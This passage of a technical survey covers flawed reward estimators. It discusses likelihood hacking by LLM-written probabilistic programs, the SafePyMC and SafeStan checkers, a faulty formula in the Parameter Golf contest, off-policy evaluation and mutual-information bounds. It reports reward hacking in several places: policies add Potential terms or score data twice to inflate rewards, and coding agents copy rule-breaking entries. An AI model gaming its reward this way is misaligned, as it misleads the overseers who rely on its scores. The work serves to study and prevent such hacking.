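because squaring a probability below one makes it smaller. Double counting pays only where a density exceeds one, which can happen with continuous data. If a program observes one measurement twice from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the total is 1/(2σ√π). That is 0.28 for σ = 1 and 2.8 for σ = 0.1. The result depends on the units: a standard deviation of 0.1 metres makes double counting profitable near the mean, but the same spread recorded as 10 centimetres makes it costly.

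One of the programs that reached the +20 cap observed its tosses twice, first through a uniform density on [0, 1] and then through the usual coin likelihood. The uniform density equals one, so the extra observation did not change the score. The reward came from a Potential term, −10 log(p + 10⁻⁶).

### What appeared in training

The policy was Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, and its instructions listed Potential and custom densities among the allowed constructs. Karwowski and colleagues trained it twice, for 29 and 28 steps, requesting 800 programs at each step. Every five steps they ran the eight-outcome test on five to ten programs.

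| | Run 1 | Run 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Valid programs | 17,522 | 17,042 |
| Programs containing Potential | 804 (4.6%) | 606 (3.6%) |
| Programs with a positive log score | 64 | 42 |
| Programs at the +20 cap | 5 | 12 |
| Highest failure rate in one periodic check | 12.5% | 20.0% |

In both runs the test found a non-normalised program by step 5, one out of eight checked each time. The highest failure rates come from checks of so few programs that 20 per cent can mean one in five.

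The hacks appeared almost from the start, with a disguised regulariser that scored +7.62 at step 0 and the constant of 9.21 nats at step 2. A heuristic classifier flagged 0.79 per cent of 1,400 programs by seven untrained language models as exploits. At that rate, a batch of 800 would contain about six before any training. To learn the trick, the policy therefore only needed to write such programs occasionally and receive a large reward for them.

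It is less clear whether training then made hacking much more common. Karwowski and colleagues report violation rates well above the untrained baseline, but the comparison is loose because the policy they trained is not among the seven untrained models, and a program can contain Potential without gaining from it. Only about 0.3 per cent of valid programs had a positive score. When they enumerated all eight outcomes for 961 programs from six training runs without any safety check, 11 programs (1.1 per cent) had the wrong total.

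A second experiment used a regression task instead of coin tosses. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct wrote programs in Stan, another modelling language, to predict y from a single covariate. The reward was the average log density that a program gave to held-out points. The code computed this average by quadrature, a deterministic method that sums over a grid of values for the one unknown coefficient, so sampling noise did not affect the reward.

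Hacks still appeared. One program added its squared residuals to its score, so worse predictions raised the score. It reached 1,841.57, while the average reward was −2.86.

The policy didn't converge on these programs. Over 200 steps the share of groups containing a hack rose slightly, but the 95 per cent confidence interval for the trend includes zero. By the end only about 5 per cent of the programs in a batch were distinct, and most were ordinary regressions. The prompts may have helped the policy find the hacks, since one of the example programs scored the same data twice.

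The two experiments show that a policy can find likelihood hacks quickly, and that exact integration does not prevent this. The experiments are weaker evidence that a policy trained for longer would come to rely on these hacks.

### A language in which programs cannot hack

Karwowski and colleagues also defined a small modelling language in which every program has a total of one. It has three restrictions:

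- A program must observe each data point exactly once, and cannot use its value for anything else beforehand.
- It cannot add arbitrary terms to the score.
- It can observe data only from proper probability distributions. Adding two densities gives a total of two, so the language forbids it, but a weighted mixture is allowed.

A program may freely use the value of a data point it has already observed. For example, a time series model can observe Monday's temperature and use it to predict Tuesday's. A program may also choose between two models at random, as long as both observe the same data. But it may not choose a model based on the value of a toss it hasn't yet observed.

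The proof that these rules suffice works through a program piece by piece. Drawing a value from a proper distribution has total probability one. So does observing a data point, once we sum over all the values it could have taken. When one piece follows another, we sum over the later piece's data first. That sum is one whatever happened earlier, which leaves only the earlier piece, whose total is also one. For the honest coin program, this amounts to

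Σ ∫ p^h (1 − p)^(3−h) dp = ∫ (p + (1 − p))³ dp = ∫ 1 dp = 1,

where h is the number of heads in each outcome. Most of the technical work goes into showing that the order of summing and integrating can always be swapped in this way.

The theorem applies to the language as defined, where numbers are exact. Karwowski and colleagues point out that it can't rule out implementation failures such as numerical overflow.

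### Checkers for real languages

Two checkers approximate these rules. SafePyMC inspects a PyMC model before inference and rejects it if it contains Potential, uses a custom density, or fails to observe the supplied data. It rejected all 20 exploits in a test set chosen from the highest-scoring programs and accepted one honest program. Of 37,339 valid programs from all the training campaigns, 116 had a positive score, and SafePyMC rejected all of them.

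These results give little evidence about how often SafePyMC rejects honest programs, or about hacks with scores of zero or less. The program that computes p from the tosses observes the supplied data and contains no forbidden term, so it appears to satisfy all three of SafePyMC's rules. Python also lets a program alter its own objects while running, so no checker of this kind can be complete.

SafeStan applies stricter rules to Stan, whose more limited syntax makes hacks easier to rule out. It checks a program's text without running it, and requires each protected data variable and each parameter to have exactly one distribution. Karwowski and colleagues ran a lightweight version in the training loop for 12 steps, first translating each PyMC program into Stan. It penalised eight of 4,800 programs, five of which only mentioned Potential in a comment.

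In a separate run, the language model GPT-5.2 judged 9,203 programs and labelled five as likelihood hacking. The training code penalised the three of those five that the model had labelled with at least 80 per cent confidence.

The coin experiments only weakly support the published abstract's claim that SafeStan "suppresses LH under optimisation pressure". The eight-outcome test found no wrong totals among 218 programs from training with SafeStan, compared with 11 among 961 from training without any check. If SafeStan had changed nothing, 218 independent programs would still contain no hacks about 8 per cent of the time. For training with the language-model judge, the test found none among 420, which would happen by chance less than 1 per cent of the time. The stronger argument for SafeStan is that its rules follow a proof, so it doesn't depend on earlier examples of hacks.

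Such rules may exclude useful models. Karwowski and colleagues collected 1,163 distinct Stan models from public sources and asked a language model to translate each one into SafeStan. They ran the originals and the translations to check that the results matched. SafeStan accepted 315 models unchanged and another 406 after mechanical edits, or 62 per cent in total. Compatibility ranged from 49 to 88 per cent across sources.

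The most common obstacle, found in 164 models, was an improper prior, whose total probability is infinite. Rejecting these models is correct when evidence is the reward, because a model with an improper prior has no valid evidence. Replacing these priors with wide proper ones and adding a built-in mixture construct to SafeStan would raise the share to an estimated 79.5 per cent. Many of the remaining models have hand-written likelihoods, such as those for censored data or hidden states, and each of these likelihoods would need a trusted built-in version.

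### The same fault in a compression contest

People make the same error without any reinforcement learning. In March 2026 OpenAI launched Parameter Golf, a contest in which entrants had at most ten minutes on eight processors to train the best language model that fits in 16 megabytes. The score was bits per byte, the negative base-2 log-probability of unseen text divided by the text's length in bytes, so lower was better. The baseline scored 1.2244. *Parameter Golf* (Paudel and Sheshappanavar, 2026) reports that the best verified entry reached 1.058.

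Some entries claimed scores between 0.8 and 1.0. The blog post *Parameter Golf*, about the contest of the same name, traces these scores to a faulty formula. The entries combined a language model, which predicts tokens, with a classical compressor, which predicts single bytes. To put both on the same scale, they gave each byte of an n-byte token with probability p the probability p^(1/n), which is larger than p. The probabilities of all possible next bytes then added up to more than one.

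Suppose four two-byte tokens are equally likely and each starts with a different byte. A correct model gives the first byte probability 0.25 and the second byte probability 1, for a loss of 2 bits per token. The faulty formula gives both bytes 0.5, which leaves the loss unchanged because 0.5 × 0.5 is also 0.25. But averaging it equally with a byte predictor that matches the correct model gives the two bytes 0.375 and 0.75, and the loss falls to 1.83 bits. No valid probability model can average less than 2 bits on four equally likely tokens. The blog post reports that the corrected method did worse than the baseline.

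Rerunning such an entry would reproduce its score, since the fault is in the formula. Invalid scores also spread. OpenAI's *What Parameter Golf taught us* describes coding agents that copied rule-breaking entries because those entries scored unusually well, though it doesn't say which rules they broke.

Such scores can also mislead later analysis. Paudel and Sheshappanavar excluded 48 entries below 0.9 because they suspected them of training on the test data. They then found that, among strong entries, only blending in simple counts of short token or byte sequences still clearly helped. Their cutoff would keep faulty scores between 0.9 and 1.0, so part of that advantage may come from the formula.

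### Faults that normalisation does not catch

A program whose probabilities sum to one can still earn an undeserved reward by memorising the training data. If the policy has access to the training sequence tail, head, tail, it can write a program that gives that sequence probability one and every other sequence zero. The log score is then zero, the highest possible when the probabilities sum to one. Scoring on held-out data exposes this memorisation.

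A correct total also doesn't show that the *estimate* is accurate. Karwowski and colleagues audited the 108 positive-scoring programs from their two main runs. They confirmed a wrong total in 86 and could not resolve the other 22 numerically. SafePyMC rejected all 22, and a positive score on binary data is always a fault, but the audit doesn't establish whether the added terms fully explain those scores or the sampler also failed. Karwowski and colleagues name attacks on a failing inference algorithm as a risk for future work, and none of their confirmed hacks is such an attack.

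In *Large Language Bayes Is Not Reparameterisation-Invariant*, Xu (2026) measured an inference error that no normalisation test could detect. Large Language Bayes, which Domke proposed in 2025, asks a language model for many candidate programs and weights each by the exponential of a lower bound on its log evidence. Xu wrote two versions of a textbook model of results from eight schools. The centred version draws each school's effect from a normal distribution with an unknown mean and spread. The non-centred version draws a standard normal number for each school, multiplies it by the spread and adds the mean. Both versions define the same model, so their evidence is equal on any given data set.

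The bounds for the two versions still differ. With a simple normal proposal, the ELBO is −33.41 for the centred version and −31.61 for the non-centred one, while the true log evidence is −31.31. The non-centred version therefore gets 6.1 times as much weight, even though the model is the same. Averaging 2,000 draws inside the logarithm reduces this ratio only to 2.2. A better proposal, of the kind Large Language Bayes uses, gives a ratio of 1.9 with 20 draws, but 8.9 in a similar model with 64 groups.

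This happens because a normal proposal fits the posterior better in some coordinates than in others. The Laplace approximation earlier changed for the same reason when a program described the coin by its log-odds. The better version depends on the model and the data, so designers can't fix the problem by always requiring one form. In Xu's tests with counts and yes-or-no outcomes, the centred version had the tighter bound.

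Xu did not train a policy to exploit this, but language models already write programs that vary in a way training could exploit. Among 360 programs from six language models, the share in centred form ranged from none to all across the models. Training on such a bound would reward whichever form suits the proposal, so a worse statistical model in that form could outrank a better one.

Xu's remedy is to generate the alternative forms from templates, check numerically that they define the same model, and score the model by its tightest bound. The highest of several exact lower bounds is still a lower bound. But if the code picks the higher of two noisy estimates, each unbiased for the evidence before the logarithm, the score can exceed the log evidence on average by at most log 2, or 0.69 nats, under the log N limit.

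## Control the variance of rewards estimated from logged data

The estimators so far score outputs that the current policy has just written. But generating new outputs can take a lot of compute, and trying out a new recommendation system exposes real users to its mistakes. Designers therefore often judge a new policy from a log of an old policy's actions and the rewards they earned. The new policy would have chosen a different mix of actions, so designers have to reweight the log even if every reward in it is exact. The size of the error in the reweighted estimate depends on the new policy.

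### The inverse-propensity estimator

Suppose the log holds n independent choices by the old policy. Each entry records the action aᵢ, its reward rᵢ and the probability μ(aᵢ) with which the old policy chose it. The inverse-propensity estimate of a new policy π is

V̂(π) = (w₁r₁ + … + wₙrₙ)/n, where wᵢ = π(aᵢ)/μ(aᵢ).

These are importance weights with the old policy as the proposal, so an action that the new policy takes twice as often as the old one counts double. Over the old policy's choices, each term averages

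Σ μ(a) × (π(a)/μ(a)) × r(a) = Σ π(a) r(a),

which is the new policy's true reward. The estimate is therefore unbiased for any policy that we choose without looking at the log, provided that the old policy sometimes takes every action the new one might take.

Training uses the log to estimate each policy's reward and favours the policy with the highest estimate. By the optimizer's curse, that estimate is too high on average. Suppose the old policy takes each of four actions a quarter of the time, and the actions earn 2 (A), 3 (B), 1 (C) and 0 (D). A log of four entries happens to contain A twice, B once, C once and D not at all. The table gives scores for the four policies that always take the same action.

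| New policy | True reward | Average weight | Estimate | Estimate after subtracting 5 from every reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 2 | 2 | 4 | −6 |
| Always B | 3 | 1 | 3 | −2 |
| Always C | 1 | 1 | 1 | −4 |
| Always D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The policy that always takes A gets the highest estimated reward, 4, although no policy can earn more than 3. Over all possible logs of four entries, the highest estimate averages 4.125. More passes over the same log do not reduce this error.

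### Propensity overfitting

Action A wins in the table because it appears twice in the log, not because it earns the most. *The Self-Normalized Estimator for Counterfactual Learning* (Swaminathan and Joachims, 2015) calls this propensity overfitting. A policy can raise its estimate by moving probability onto whatever actions the log contains when rewards are positive, or away from them when rewards are negative. Subtracting 5 from every reward shouldn't change which action is best, but it makes the worst action, D, win because a policy that never takes a logged action gets an estimate of zero.

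Adding a constant c to every reward adds c times the average weight to the estimate. For any fixed policy, the expected value of the average weight over possible logs is exactly 1, so the average should be about 1. An average far from 1 is a warning sign, and the code can compute it without the true rewards.

The error can be much larger when the policy sees an input before it acts. In an example from Swaminathan and Joachims, there are k possible inputs and k actions, and the old policy picks actions at random. The correct action earns a reward of 2 and any other earns 1. If k is 100 and no input appears twice in the log, a policy that repeats each logged action gets an estimate of at least 100, though the best policy earns only 2. With 1,000 entries that cover every input, some policy still gets an estimate of at least 10.

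### Clipping and normalising the weights

The simplest remedy is to clip the weights at a limit M. If the old policy takes an action one time in a thousand and the new one always takes it, that action's weight is 1,000 without clipping. As with evidence estimates, clipping adds bias. It can only lower the estimate when rewards are positive, which is the safer direction, but it raises the estimate when they are negative. Clipping also doesn't prevent propensity overfitting. In the example, a limit of 2 halves every estimate, so A still has the highest one.

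Self-normalisation divides by the sum of the weights instead of by n:

V̂(π) = (w₁r₁ + … + wₙrₙ)/(w₁ + … + wₙ).

The result is a weighted average of the logged rewards, so it stays within their range, and adding a constant to every reward adds the same constant to the estimate. It is slightly biased, but the bias disappears as the log grows. In the example, the estimates for A, B and C equal their true rewards, so B ranks highest.

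However, a policy can exploit the self-normalised estimate by choosing actions that are missing from the log. A policy that takes D 99 per cent of the time and B otherwise also gets an estimate of 3, because B is its only action in the log, but its true reward is 0.03. *Multi-Objective Recommendation via Multivariate Policy Learning* (2024) describes the same problem with continuous actions, where a policy can raise its estimate by moving towards or beyond the edge of what the old policy tried.

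A baseline closes this loophole. The code subtracts a number b from each reward before weighting and adds it back to the final estimate. The estimate is unbiased if we fix b in advance, and any missing probability gets a reward of b instead of zero. With b = 2, the four actions score 2, 3, 1 and 2, and the mixture of D and B scores 2.01, so B scores highest. *Additive Control Variates Dominate Self-Normalisation in Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) argues that additive corrections like this one are better in general than self-normalisation. The choice of b still matters, because a low value draws the policy towards logged actions and a high value drives it away from them.

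### Penalising the variance

None of these corrections takes account of how uncertain each estimate is. Swaminathan and Joachims (2015), in *Counterfactual Risk Minimization*, therefore maximise

V̂(π) − λ s(π)/√n,

where V̂ uses clipped weights, s(π) is the standard deviation of the weighted rewards in the log, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. In the example, the standard error s/√n is 2.31 for always taking A and 0.41 for keeping the old policy. With λ = 2, A's score falls from 4 to −0.62, while the old policy's falls from 2 to 1.18. The penalty favours policies close to the old one, so it can also reject a real improvement that the log barely covers.

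The penalty comes from a bound that holds for every policy in a class at once, so it still holds for the policy that is selected. But the bound is loose. With rewards between 0 and 1, a thousand entries, a clipping limit of 10 and 95 per cent confidence, one of its terms alone subtracts at least 0.80 from the estimated reward. Swaminathan and Joachims instead tune λ on held-out data. They also shift rewards so that the lowest possible reward is zero. If rewards are negative, a policy that never takes the logged actions gets an estimate of zero, the highest possible, with no variance, so the penalty doesn't lower its score.

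Both papers test their methods on four data sets in which each item can have several labels. The old policy was a model trained on 5 per cent of the correct labels. It labelled the training items four times, and the log recorded only how many labels it got wrong, not which ones. The table gives the self-normalisation paper's results as the average number of wrong labels per test item over ten runs.

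| Training method | Scene | Yeast | TMC | LYRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old policy | 1.511 | 5.577 | 3.442 | 1.459 |
| Variance penalty, negative rewards | 2.059 | 5.441 | 17.305 | 2.399 |
| Variance penalty, positive rewards | 1.200 | 4.520 | 2.152 | 0.914 |
| Self-normalised, no penalty | 1.072 | 3.905 | 3.609 | 0.806 |
| Self-normalised with penalty | 1.045 | 3.876 | 2.072 | 0.799 |
| Trained on all correct labels | 0.657 | 2.830 | 1.187 | 0.222 |

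With negative rewards, the policy trained on TMC got 17 of 22 labels wrong, worse than guessing. Its average weight was 0.000, so it had learned to avoid the logged actions. With positive rewards, average weights ranged from 1.2 to 5.4 across the data sets, while self-normalisation kept them between 0.8 and 1. Self-normalisation alone, without the penalty, did slightly worse than the old policy on TMC.

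The penalty also makes training slower. *Safe, Efficient, and Robust Reinforcement Learning for Ranking and Diffusion Models* (2025) points out that computing the penalty requires a pass over the whole log, which scales poorly. Swaminathan and Joachims use an approximation that they update once per pass, but it doesn't work for the self-normalised version.

### Requiring a lower confidence bound

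A stricter approach accepts a new policy only if the data show with high confidence that it is good enough. *High-Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) derives a lower confidence bound for this purpose. The method caps each weighted reward, and since the rewards are never negative, a lower bound on the capped average is also a lower bound on the true average.

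*High Confidence Policy Improvement* (2015) uses a fifth of the log to find one candidate policy and the rest to test it. If the lower bound on the candidate's performance is below a required score, the method returns no new policy. Keeping the test data separate matters because testing two candidates on the same data, each with a 5 per cent error rate, can give a 10 per cent chance of approving a bad one.

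On Mountain Car, a simulated task of driving an underpowered car uphill, the capped bound needed 900 recorded episodes to approve an improvement, or 400 when cross-validation limited how far the candidate could move from the old policy. A bootstrap bound, which resamples the data and gives only an approximate guarantee, needed as few as 50. In repeated rounds of improvement, fewer than 0.6 per cent of approvals were wrong on Mountain Car, and none were wrong on a grid task or a digital marketing task. These runs reused test data from earlier rounds, which the strict guarantee doesn't allow. *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement", ICML 2015* (Thomas, 2017) adds that the error limit grows with each round, so at 5 per cent per round it reaches 100 per cent after 20 rounds and no longer guarantees anything.

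A model of the rewards can tighten the bound. Doubly robust estimators use the model's predictions for the new policy and apply importance weights only to the model's errors on the logged data. In a Mountain Car experiment, *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2015) found larger policy improvements with a doubly robust estimator than with plain importance weighting, which ruled out policies far from the old one. Most of the candidate policies in that experiment were good, which favoured the less cautious doubly robust estimator.

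Research on offline reinforcement learning, which trains only on recorded data, calls this approach pessimism. Suppose a penalty Γ(π) is at least as large as the estimation error for every policy π, so that V̂(π) − Γ(π) is a lower bound on the true reward. As with evidence lower bounds, the policy with the highest bound falls short of the best policy by at most the gap between the best policy's true reward and its bound, which here is at most 2Γ(best). A policy with little data also cannot be chosen merely because chance inflated its estimate. *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (2020) proves that such a penalty removes the error from records that make a policy look good by chance, but that no method can remove the uncertainty left by a lack of data about the best policy.

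### Training language models on old samples

Language-model training faces the same problem when older copies of the policy write the texts. A text's weight is the product of the probability ratios of all its tokens, so small differences add up. The effective sample size,

ESS = (w₁ + … + wₙ)²/(w₁² + … + wₙ²),

measures how many equally weighted samples would be about as informative. It equals n when all weights are equal and 1 when one weight dominates. If the log ratios of 1,000 tokens vary independently and normally with standard deviation 0.05, the ESS of a large batch is about 8 per cent of n. Doubling that standard deviation reduces it to about one sample in 22,000.

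*Stable Asynchrony* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems, using texts generated by copies of the model up to ten updates old. Even with the weights clipped at 8, the ESS collapsed. The policy then moved sharply away from those copies, and accuracy fell. The paper's remedy shrinks each update, multiplying it by the square root of the ratio of ESS/n to its value in ordinary training, and uses a baseline that minimises the gradient's variance. The table compares this remedy with training that waits for fresh texts.

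| Test | Fresh texts | GPU hours | Older texts with remedy | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 38.4% | 143.2 | 41.9% | 89.6 |
| MATH-500 | 72.0% | 134.4 | 71.6% | 92.8 |
| AIME 2025 | 26.7% | 420.2 | 27.8% | 168.9 |

The AIME run used texts at most two updates old. A high ESS, like a small estimated variance, can also mean that the batch missed the rare large weights.

Leaving out the importance weights causes a different failure, which *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues, 2025) analyses. Training keeps pushing down the probability of each wrong answer in the log, without limit, even after the policy has almost stopped giving that answer. Adding a constant to every reward pulls the policy towards the old one, while subtracting a constant pushes it away. The paper's method gives correct answers a weight of 1 and wrong answers their importance weight,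 capped at 1. This reduces the push from a wrong answer as it becomes rare, but the update no longer follows the gradient of the true reward.

They trained Llama 3 8B on a fixed set of answers to GSM8K questions. Without importance weights, accuracy rose at first and then collapsed, while their method kept improving. Ordinary importance weights did as well as their method in the standard set-up. But with more wrong answers and much looser gradient clipping, ordinary weights made the model worse than it was before training, while their method still improved it.

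The constant also sets the relative weight of correct and wrong answers. With rewards of +1 and −1, subtracting the mean reward gives the two groups equal total weight. Le Roux and colleagues got the best accuracy when correct answers had 10 to 20 per cent of the weight. But *Trinity-RFT* (2025) reports that subtracting the group mean can work with old samples, so the mean is a reasonable starting point, though it may not be the best choice.

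### What a low effective sample size means

A policy that exploits a flawed reward may behave very differently from the old policy, and so may have a low ESS. *A gated Wordle testbed for hacking-vs-benign attribution from logs*, a small 2026 study, tested whether a low ESS is a useful sign of reward hacking in a word-guessing game with 156 possible words. The log held 2,000 games by a well-behaved half-billion-parameter model that chose a random word 15 per cent of the time. The flawed reward gave too much credit for correct letters in the wrong place, and the true reward was higher for faster solutions. The last column shows how often each new policy chose words that the old policy would hardly ever choose except at random.

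| New policy | ESS/n | Unfamiliar words |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless variation | 0.64 | 5% |
| Trained on the flawed reward, not hacked | 0.48 | 2% |
| Worse on both rewards | 0.12 | 12% |
| Better on both rewards | 0.03 | 1% |
| Higher flawed reward, true reward unchanged | 0.00 | 12% |
| Three reward-hacked policies | 0.00 | 15–16% |

All three hacked policies had an effective sample size (ESS) near zero, but so did a policy whose true reward hadn't changed, and a policy that really improved had an ESS below the study's reliability threshold of 0.05. The share of unfamiliar words separated hacked policies from the others better, although it was the same for the policy with unchanged true reward as for the one that got worse. The study also compared a hacked policy with a harmless one whose weights had similar variance. None of the six log-based measures met the criterion set in advance for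 detecting hacking rather than distance from the old policy.

Seven attempts to produce hacking through reinforcement learning failed, so the study trained the hacked policies to imitate a scripted player. This may have moved them further from the old policy than training on the flawed reward would have. The study also used only one random seed for each log-based evaluation and one flawed reward for all the hacked policies. A low ESS is therefore a reason to run the new policy and score its outputs, not to reject it.

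## Choose an estimator when the reward is information gained

Logged data can't show what would happen under actions the old policy never took, so someone has to collect new data. Designers can train a policy to choose which measurement to make or which question to ask next, and the natural reward is how much information its choices yield. Computing that reward requires a new estimate of the evidence (the marginal likelihood) for every outcome.

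### Where the evidence enters

Let θ be the unknown quantity, d the experiment (the "design") and y its outcome. The mutual information between θ and y, also called the expected information gain, is

I(d) = E[log p(y | θ, d) − log p(y | d)],

averaged over values of θ from the prior and the outcomes they produce. The first term is a likelihood, which is usually easy to compute. The second is the log evidence for y. Mutual information also equals the average KL divergence of the posterior from the prior, so it measures how far we expect the outcome to move our beliefs.

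For three tosses of a coin whose chance of heads is uniform, the log likelihood averages −1.5 and the log evidence averages −1.936, so the expected information gain is 0.436 nats. The other definition, the average divergence of the posterior from the prior, gives the same value. The divergence is 0.235 nats when the tosses are mixed and 0.636 when all three are alike, and each case happens half the time.

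Foster, Ivanova and colleagues (2021) prove in *Deep Adaptive Design* that the total gain from a series of experiments has the same form, with the whole history of designs and outcomes in place of y. By Chatterjee and Diaconis's result, the number of prior draws needed to estimate the evidence is roughly the exponential of the posterior's divergence from the prior. Good designs are hard to score because that divergence is the reward here. A history that reveals 12 nats needs about 160,000 draws.

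### Five estimators

Nested Monte Carlo replaces p(y | d) with the average likelihood over L fresh prior draws. The logarithm of that average is biased low, and the formula subtracts it, so the reward is biased high. With one draw per outcome, the three tosses appear to be worth 1.5 nats instead of 0.436. The overestimate has no upper limit, because the average likelihood can be arbitrarily close to zero.

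The contrastive bound adds the true θ, which the code knows because it simulated the outcome, to the L draws. With K = L + 1 values in total, the reward is

log [p(y | θ₀, d) / ((1/K) Σ p(y | θₖ, d))].

The denominator includes the numerator divided by K, so no run can exceed log K, which is 6.93 nats at K = 1,024. The average over runs never exceeds the true mutual information. If the likelihood is unknown, a trained network called a critic can instead score how well each θ matches y. This version is called InfoNCE.

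The Barber–Agakov bound avoids computing the evidence by training a model q to infer θ from the outcome y. The bound is E[log q(θ | y) − log p(θ)], and it falls short of the mutual information by the average KL divergence of the posterior from q.

NWJ and MINE use a critic T(θ, y) to compare matched pairs with mismatched ones, in which θ and y come from separate draws:

- NWJ: (average of T on matched pairs) − (average of e^(T−1) on mismatched pairs)
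- MINE: (average of T on matched pairs) − log(average of e^T on mismatched pairs)

NWJ and MINE both give lower bounds on mutual information if the averages are exact. With a finite sample, NWJ's estimate of its bound is still unbiased, but MINE's is too high on average because it takes the logarithm of a sample average.

Suppose a detector identifies without error which of 22,026 equally likely positions holds an object. The mutual information is log 22,026, or 10 nats. The table shows single estimates from 1,023 mismatched draws, with the best possible q and critic.

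| Estimator | 95% of runs | Most other runs |
|---|---|---|
| Barber–Agakov | 10 | 10 |
| Contrastive | 6.93 | 6.24 |
| NWJ | 11 | −10.5 |
| MINE | Infinite | 6.93 |
| Nested Monte Carlo | Infinite | 6.93 |

A few runs that are far too low bring NWJ's average down to exactly 10. *Understanding the Limitations of Variational Mutual Information Estimators* (Song and Ermon, 2019) proves that with the best critic, NWJ's variance is at least (e^I − 1)/n for n mismatched pairs. MINE's variance grows at the same rate when n is large. Here NWJ's standard deviation is 4.6 nats, and at 20 nats of information the same precision would require more than 22 million pairs. A worse critic can give lower variance, but its bound is looser.

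Song and Ermon reduce the variance by clipping the ratios in MINE's second term, which gave a better balance of bias and variance on standard benchmarks. But clipping large ratios shrinks the term that MINE subtracts, so the estimate can exceed the true value. They also checked whether estimators gave zero for independent variables, never rose when the data were processed further, and doubled for two independent copies. On images, none of the existing estimators they tested passed every check. Estimators that model the distributions directly did badly when mutual information was low, while those that use a critic did badly when it was high.

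### What samples alone can certify

A better critic cannot remove the limit on large values. Suppose an estimator uses only N samples of θ and y to compute a lower bound on their mutual information, and the bound must hold with 99 per cent confidence for any distribution. *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* (McAllester and Stratos, 2018) proves that, for N of at least 50, this lower bound is at most 2 log N + 5 with probability at least 0.96. For 1,024 samples, that limit is 18.9 nats.

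A lower bound on KL(p‖q) estimated from N samples of q can't reliably exceed log N, even if p is known exactly. The proof mixes p into q with weight 1/N. The divergence of p from this mixture is at most log N, because the mixture gives every outcome at least 1/N of its probability under p. But with probability at least 1/4, N samples from the mixture all come from q, in which case they are distributed exactly like N samples of q. A rule that rarely overestimates the divergence for the mixture will therefore rarely return more than log N for q.

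MINE's estimate can exceed this because its critic can memorise the sample. If the critic outputs 20 on a thousand matched pairs and 0 on the mismatched ones, the estimate is 20 nats, even when θ and y are independent. McAllester and Stratos also found an error in the original proof that MINE needs only a moderate number of samples.

Designers who wrote the simulator have samples and also know the prior. Suppose θ is one of a billion equally likely values, and a model q identifies it correctly in all 300 fresh tests, assigning the correct value probability 0.99 each time. The Barber–Agakov bound then certifies more than 20 nats with 99 per cent confidence, which exceeds 2 log 300 + 5 ≈ 16.4.

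McAllester and Stratos suggest giving up the guarantee and estimating mutual information as one entropy minus another, each estimated from the log loss of a fitted model. This did better than existing lower bounds in their synthetic experiments. However, a policy rewarded with this estimate could increase its reward by producing outcomes that the model for the first entropy predicts badly. *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* (2019) describes a related upper bound that replaces p(y) with a fitted model. It usually serves to limit how much information a representation carries, where overestimating the information is safe.

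### What a maximising policy would choose

These errors affect the choice of design. The object is now in one of 1,000 positions, and there are two detectors to choose from. Detector A identifies the exact position but gives a random reading 3 per cent of the time. Detector B only narrows the position to a group of ten, but gives a random reading one time in a billion.

| | True information | Nested Monte Carlo, 10 draws | Contrastive, 10 draws plus the truth |
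|---|---|---|---|
| Detector A | 6.57 | 10.0 | 2.32 |
| Detector B | 4.61 | 23.1 | 2.33 |

Nested Monte Carlo ranks B, the worse detector, far above A. Ten draws usually miss the right group, so the estimated evidence for B's reading is about one in a hundred billion instead of one in a hundred. A policy trained on this estimate would increase its reward by making wrong answers ever more improbable, which adds almost no information. The contrastive bound also ranks B first, but by only 0.01 nats, because both detectors score close to its ceiling of log 11, or 2.40. A policy trained on this bound would stop improving near the ceiling or settle on B. With 10,000 draws, both estimators put A at about 6.6 nats and B at 4.6.

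With NWJ, plain averaging would still move towards A in the long run, but rare mismatched pairs with huge ratios would dominate some batches. A rule that keeps the highest scores would favour runs that did not sample those pairs.

### Policies that design experiments

These predictions come from arithmetic. In the main experiments, Foster and colleagues trained policies on the contrastive lower bound and used the nested Monte Carlo upper bound only to check them. They chose the lower bound for training because its ratios cannot grow without limit, which makes it more stable. As with bounds on evidence, when a policy raises an exact lower bound, its true information gain is at least as large as that bound. The upper bound then limits how much larger the gain could be.

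Deep Adaptive Design (DAD) trains a policy network that takes the history so far and outputs the next design. In one task, the policy takes 30 measurements to locate two hidden signal sources in a plane. DAD's information gain was between 10.93 and 12.38 nats, compared with 8.84 to 8.91 for the best fixed set of measurements. A conventional method that re-optimises after every measurement got 8.78 to 9.06 and took about two and a half hours to choose 30 measurements, while DAD took 0.05 seconds.

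A second task consisted of 20 questions about whether a person prefers money now or later. DAD gained 5.02 to 5.12 nats, compared with 4.45 to 4.54 for a specialised method. In a third task, about the spread of an infection, the gain could be calculated without bounds. It was 2.113 for DAD, 2.076 for the conventional method and 2.023 for fixed designs. DAD's lead over the conventional method is uncertain because the latter's standard error is 0.034.

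The ceiling did less harm than the detectors suggest. Foster and colleagues trained the source-finding policy with 2,000 contrastive draws, which capped its training reward at 7.60 nats. When they evaluated it with 500,000 draws, it gained at least 10.93 nats. The reward keeps rising as the policy gains more information, but more slowly near the ceiling. For a history that reveals I nats, the average reward is at most log(1 + Le^(−I)) below the ceiling. With 2,000 draws and a gain of 9 nats, further improvement can add at most 0.22 nats of reward. DAD follows the gradient through the simulator in this task, which may explain why so weak a signal was enough. If a policy were trained only on scores, noise could hide that signal.

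In *Optimizing Sequential Experimental Design with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Blau, Bonilla and colleagues (2022) trained policies from scores alone, using a bound with 100,000 contrastive draws and a ceiling of 11.51 nats. They split the bound into a reward for each experiment's contribution. On source finding, this policy gained 11.73 to 12.36 nats, compared with 10.97 to 12.38 for DAD in their tests. When they gave the same total reward all at the end, the policy gained only 9.79 to 9.90 nats.

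The second task shows why upper bounds are poor for choosing a policy. A person rates pairs of baskets of goods on a sliding scale, and the goal is to learn the person's preferences from ten ratings. The table gives bounds from ten million draws.

| Method | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Random designs | 8.10 | 16.45 |
| Re-optimising after each rating | 9.55 | 24.40 |
| DAD | 10.77 | 13.37 |
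| Reinforcement learning | 13.97 | 17.79 |

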